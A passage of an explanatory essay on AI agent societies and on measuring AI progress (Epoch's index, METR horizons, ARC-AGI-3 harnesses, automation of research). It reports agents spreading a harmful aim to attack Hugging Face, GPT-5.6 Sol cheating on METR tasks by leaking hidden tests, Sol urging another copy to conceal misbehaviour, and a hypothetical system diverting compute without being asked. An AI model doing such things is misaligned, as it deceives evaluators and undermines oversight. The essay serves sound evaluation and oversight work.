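| The agent wants only its own passing score | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Training made it inclined to help other agents | Helps | Helps |
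| It picks up the aim from the group | Doesn't help | Helps |

Nobody has reported such a test. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They do mention OpenAI's statement that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May. If cooperating raised the agents' scores in training, it could have strengthened the habit. So the behaviour seems more likely to have come from an existing tendency than from an aim that appeared in July. The pressure recruiters put on other agents is some evidence for the third explanation, and both explanations could be partly true.

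Attacking Hugging Face was an unforeseen instrumental goal, and it spread from agent to agent. The incident shows that a group can spread a harmful aim within days, but not that it can give its members a new final goal, which the monastery effect would require.

### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence will grow socially, not through one enormous mind improving itself. They say each earlier leap, such as those that came with language and writing, created a new social unit rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports a similar view from Farrell and others, who compare large AI models to writing, markets and bureaucracies.

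Their most interesting evidence comes from inside single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, with questions and checks between different points of view. Developers had not trained them to do this. Such exchanges became more common when training rewarded a model only for correct answers, and amplifying them showed that they contributed to accuracy.

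This evidence also supports the strongest objection to their conclusion. If one model can usefully debate within itself, intelligence may have a social structure and still belong to one system. If one company owned that system and all its copies, the result would be close to the single mind that Evans and colleagues think it is almost certainly wrong to expect. Their thesis is more convincing about how intelligence works than about how many independent parties will control it.

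They could answer that a model's internal voices share the same weights and many of the same blind spots, so separate minds would still add something. SwarmWorld's wider range of technologies gives this some support, though its agents also began identical. But isolated search achieved competitive results, so it is doubtful that a society will always do better.

Evans and colleagues also want institutions for agents, with roles like those of judge and attorney, so that AI systems can check each other. The July incident shows why it matters which systems fill these roles. If an auditor and the system it audits run on the same model, they may both tend to help each other, and separate roles might not be enough to make the audit independent.

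### Differences from human culture

Most of these groups used agents running on one model or a few, so the agents varied less than a human population. Identical agents can diverge once they have different memories, as the naming experiment shows, but they still tend to respond to the same message in the same way. This similarity may help an aim spread quickly, but it also makes it harder to tell whether agents learned the aim from each other or would each have adopted it alone.

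Their histories are also short. The board was mainly active for about five days, and many of its agents stopped at once on 12 July when their runs ended. Human customs have had to survive the deaths of the people who held them, along with famines, wars and competition from other customs. Agents can exchange a lot in five days, but we don't know whether their aims would last through many generations of models or disappear if somebody emptied the shared store.

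These agents are also still domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that human preferences shape how machine behaviour evolves. Developers can shut down a group of agents and keep its habits out of the next model. But if cheating raises test scores, they may keep the model that cheats best, or train its successor on records of successful runs. A habit that began in easily deleted messages would then be stored in the model's weights.

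## Tracking the progress of AI systems, 2019 to 2026

Developers who keep the model with the highest score assume that the score measures the ability they want. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. We learn little from a benchmark once the best models solve nearly all of it, so following progress over several years requires a way to connect old tests with new ones.

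### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The research institute Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one, B's two results make it possible to compare A with C. The method comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

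expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply scores rise as C passes D. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three numbers from the scores alone, ignoring when a model came out or how much computing went into it.

Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes.

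| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.97, and the formula turns that into 72%.

The ECI is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Wherever a model starts, ten more points multiply its odds (the expected share right divided by the share wrong) by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML. But the formula uses only the gap between C and D, so ratios depend on the numbers Epoch chose to fix the scale, which were 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 and lowered every difficulty by 100, the predictions would be the same, but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than Claude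 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15%.

The index also shows why raw percentages are hard to interpret. The laboratory's system went from solving 62 of its 100 research problems to solving 70. That is a gain of 4.5 points on the index if the problems have WeirdML's slope, but 1.7 points if they have ARC-AGI's.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using this approach to detect the sudden acceleration that automated AI research might cause. But whether the curve shows an acceleration depends partly on the assumed formula. Epoch could defend its formula by pointing out that anyone can test it by leaving out some scores and using it to predict them. This is a good defence as long as one number describes a model well. It is weaker for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at games, because a single C will predict both results badly.

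The index might also miss an intelligence explosion while it was happening. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its ability. A system far beyond every existing benchmark would have no ECI until somebody wrote harder tests.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can do. People and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the time people take. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

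Suppose a model completes half of all four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It will then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours, so a headline about "four-hour tasks" refers to tasks that the model fails half the time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates.

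| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By these figures the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end implies a doubling every 4.8 months since o1, and the high end one every 2.1 months. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concluded that the acceleration of the preceding few months might be real or a statistical artefact.

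A model with a twelve-hour time horizon isn't necessarily three times as capable as one with a four-hour horizon, even though the tasks are three times as long. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight may take much more new ability than doubling it from four minutes to eight. It could also take less, if a model that can plan and correct itself for four hours can keep doing so for eight.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Most of the tasks don't require cooperation with others or careful use of a limited resource, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and a computer can score every answer. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small and unrepresentative group of its peers. I think this second objection casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on how fast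 they are growing. If METR's testers all took twice as long as ordinary professionals, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error changed with the length of the task.

### One model with three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

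| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as success. Because the horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, a few long tasks can change it a lot. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

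The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. With a doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from a scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable, but it gives something closer to a lower limit than an estimate, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The problem is worse for a self-improving system, which usually scores its trial versions automatically, so any cheating that the scoring program doesn't detect counts as success. The laboratory would then see the figure at the top of the range and have no reason to doubt it.

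### Tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks than before. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

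METR also added tasks with no simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for self-improvement, because a system that builds its successors has to design good tests for them and judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

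Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case using internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to task selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier.

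Data from real work has its own selection problem, because engineers give better models harder and vaguer assignments. The success rate may therefore barely move while ability rises. Giving each new model the same set of real assignments would separate changes in ability from changes in difficulty. Even so, Naam's data comes from the conditions under which companies actually develop AI, so I would give it more weight than METR's original tasks in estimating how fast AI research is speeding up.

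### ARC-AGI-3 and the program around the model

In 2019 Chollet published the first ARC test with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, comes closest to that definition. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people can solve all of them.

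The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, rather than giving the percentage of games solved, so it also measures how much experience the model needed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure for people, but any measure of efficiency would place many people below 100%.

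In the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the same standard harness by September. ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on a different harness. The table gives some of the results for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

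| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves that reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

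OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed its history. The model also produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that testing with these settings is fair because it trains and sells its models with them. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions. OpenAI's method is right for a buyer who wants to know what the whole system can do. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better has to keep everything around it the same, as the standard harness does.

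Many reports exaggerate progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

A strong harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the standard harness. If the vendor's figure is accurate, two models more than 30 points apart under equal conditions both score close to 100% with stronger harnesses, and the test can't measure further improvement in either.

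Self-improvement makes progress harder to track because an agent can rewrite its own harness. If Sol had turned on those two settings itself, its score would have nearly tripled with no change to its weights. That would be self-improvement in the sense used here, but it would mostly have recovered an ability that training had already produced, which an agent can do only once. To tell whether the next round adds a new ability, the laboratory needs to score every version on both a fixed harness and the best harness the system can build.

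ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite aims, unlike most real-world problems. ARC Prize is still working out how to test for recursive self-improvement.

### How much research AI does

None of these measures shows how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show this, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. It reports, among other figures, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. But this figure measures the volume of code, so it would rise if Claude wrote twice as many lines for the same function.

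In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its own index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 development tasks from internal records of July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It used Claude to examine how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader to rate how automated that work was on Epoch's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people).

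At level AL4, the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No area of work had reached AL5.

The levels are ordinal, so the index measures how much work passed a threshold, not how far it moved. If many kinds of work were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have produced most of the jump. The graders may also have been biased, because they were versions of the product whose importance they were rating. Anthropic could check this by having people outside the company rate a sample of the same tasks.

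Even a perfect index of this kind wouldn't measure the pace of progress. If 26% of the work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If another 64% took half as long, it would go 2.4 times as fast. But if people spent all the time they saved on checking the AI's work, it would go no faster. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, whereas METR's November estimate was roughly a doubling. The two findings may describe different months or different ways of counting progress, and the redactions in METR's study make it hard to tell which.

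Staff surveys are a weaker source. After its own tests stopped being informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Even if all 16 had answered "no", that would be compatible with as many as 17% of similar staff saying "yes". METR found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

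Two other approaches evaluate results. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may judge someone else's work on their question harshly. Still, such a project could score high for automation on an index that counts tasks, since the agents did nearly all the work.

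The other approach measures how much improvement costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI get equal results. The AI gets better results on smaller budgets, and people do on larger ones. For example, suppose people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent, while an AI makes it 0.8% faster with the first $500 but can't improve it further with more money. People would need $2,000 to match the AI, so the AI's expenditure horizon is $2,000.

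METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

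This is probably the most meaningful of the measures, because dollars have a true zero and the contest measures a small piece of real AI research. It is also the narrowest. The cost of the human work is a rough estimate, and the starting program is already so optimised that only difficult improvements remain.

In October 2026 Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by companies on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index partly covers the first of these for one company.

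### An agent's score and its descendants

An agent's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well it can make the next version. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, which both favour high-scoring agents as parents. After each run, they compared the measure the system had used for each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants.

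A correlation of 1 means the first number predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. The correlations in the table give more weight to agents that attempted more tasks.

| What predicts the best descendant | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled results of the agent's line | 0.78 | 0.63 |

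Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences that the predictor accounts for. For an agent's own score, that share is between 8% and 20%.

The last row shows the remedy. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues take the concept from Julian Huxley and judge an agent by the share of tasks its whole clade passes. Suppose every agent attempts 20 tasks. Agent A passes 10, and its three offspring pass 8, 8 and 10. Agent B passes only 8, but its offspring pass 10, 11 and 13. Although A's own pass rate is higher than B's (50% against 40%), its clade's is lower (45% against 52.5%), so the Huxley–Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It also chooses partly at random, so that a line with few results still gets tried.

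The comparison is slightly unfair to the older systems, because a clade's results include information about descendants and an agent's own score does not. Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant before making the prediction, but they left in its close relatives. Some of the weak correlation may also come from noise in the agents' scores, since a score from a few tasks is a poor predictor. Neither point justifies assuming that the agent with the best score is the best parent, and a laboratory also has to work with noisy scores.

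On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system's best agent solved 34 (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50%) for SICA. These gaps are so small that luck could easily explain the order. More impressively, the new system needed less than half as many processor hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the system raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the first and last agents on 207 tasks from another benchmark that the system had never used. Their score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks that guided the search. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a smaller gain on new tasks is what one would expect if part of the first gain was specific to the original tasks.

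The clade measure scores descendants on the same benchmark, so it predicts only which lines will go on to score well. If the agents in a line pass on a trick for gaming the test, their clade will score highly.

### Gains that are not there

A system can appear to improve steadily when it is only testing many versions and keeping the best score. Suppose every version the laboratory's system produces has a 62% chance of solving each of the 100 research problems, with all results independent. A version's score will typically differ from 62 by about five points, so the highest score keeps rising as the system tests more versions.

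| Versions tested | True skill of every version | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 62% | about 71% |
| 200 | 62% | about 75% |
| 1,000 | 62% | about 78% |

Picking the best of twenty versions would be enough to produce the rise from 62 in March to 70 in April. If the laboratory gave the winner 100 new problems, it would average 62 again. The two older models in METR's training contest had gains of this kind. The language models in Stroganov's experiment rewrote their prompts for many rounds, but blind comparisons showed little improvement.

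Repeating a test rules out luck as the explanation for a high score. But a method that exploits the scoring program will succeed every time, so repetition makes it look more reliable. A system whose skills fit the test too closely will also keep scoring well, and only unfamiliar tasks will reveal the problem.

An AI system that improves itself in a loop can spend computing time building on versions that scored well by luck or through cheats inherited from earlier versions, so rising scores may hide a good deal of work that did not make the system better at its task.

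### What a usable record would contain

The laboratory needs many problems that the system never sees while improving itself. It should use them rarely, because each time the laboratory chooses a version by how well it does on these problems, they become part of the search. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 62% to 70%, the laboratory would have to test each version on about 550 problems, rather than 100. Giving both versions the same problems reduces this number somewhat.

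An evaluation should run the whole process more than once from the same starting version. If one run gains ten points and four others gain nothing, the gain was probably luck. Several runs would also help identify goal drift. If the system starts an archive in every run, the tendency was probably there from the beginning, but if it does so in only one, that suggests the tendency developed during that run. The record should include every version, even the failures, so that others can see how many attempts it took to get the best score.

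Someone outside the company should do some of the measuring and have the right to publish the results. Practice was far from that in mid-2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff for its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check its key figures.

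Finally, the record should show where the computing time went. Scores can't show diversion directly, because a system that spends 15% of its time on an archive looks just like one that improves a little more slowly. The laboratory's account might look like this, with invented figures.

| Use of computing time | Week 1 | Week 8 | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trial versions | 70% | 57% | The laboratory |
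| Testing them | 25% | 24% | The laboratory |
| Archive of old experiments | 0% | 15% | Nobody |
| Jobs with no clear purpose | 5% | 4% | Unknown |

Anthropic has published a very coarse account of this kind. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12% of the AI-driven portion. Companies can therefore collect such figures, but an archive of old experiments that an AI compiled without being asked would be hidden in the other 94%. Monitoring for dangerous behaviour might also miss it, because sorting old experiments isn't dangerous. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions it analysed in August.

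The figures should come from the software that assigns jobs to the chips, not from the system's own description of its work. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A system could also label its archive "testing", so a person has to inspect some of the jobs.

The account would still leave open whether the archive helps. The laboratory could test this by starting two groups of runs from the same saved version, giving both the same computing time, and letting only one group build archives. If the runs without archives do better on the problems set aside, the 15% was a diversion, and the difference in scores measures how much it reduced performance.
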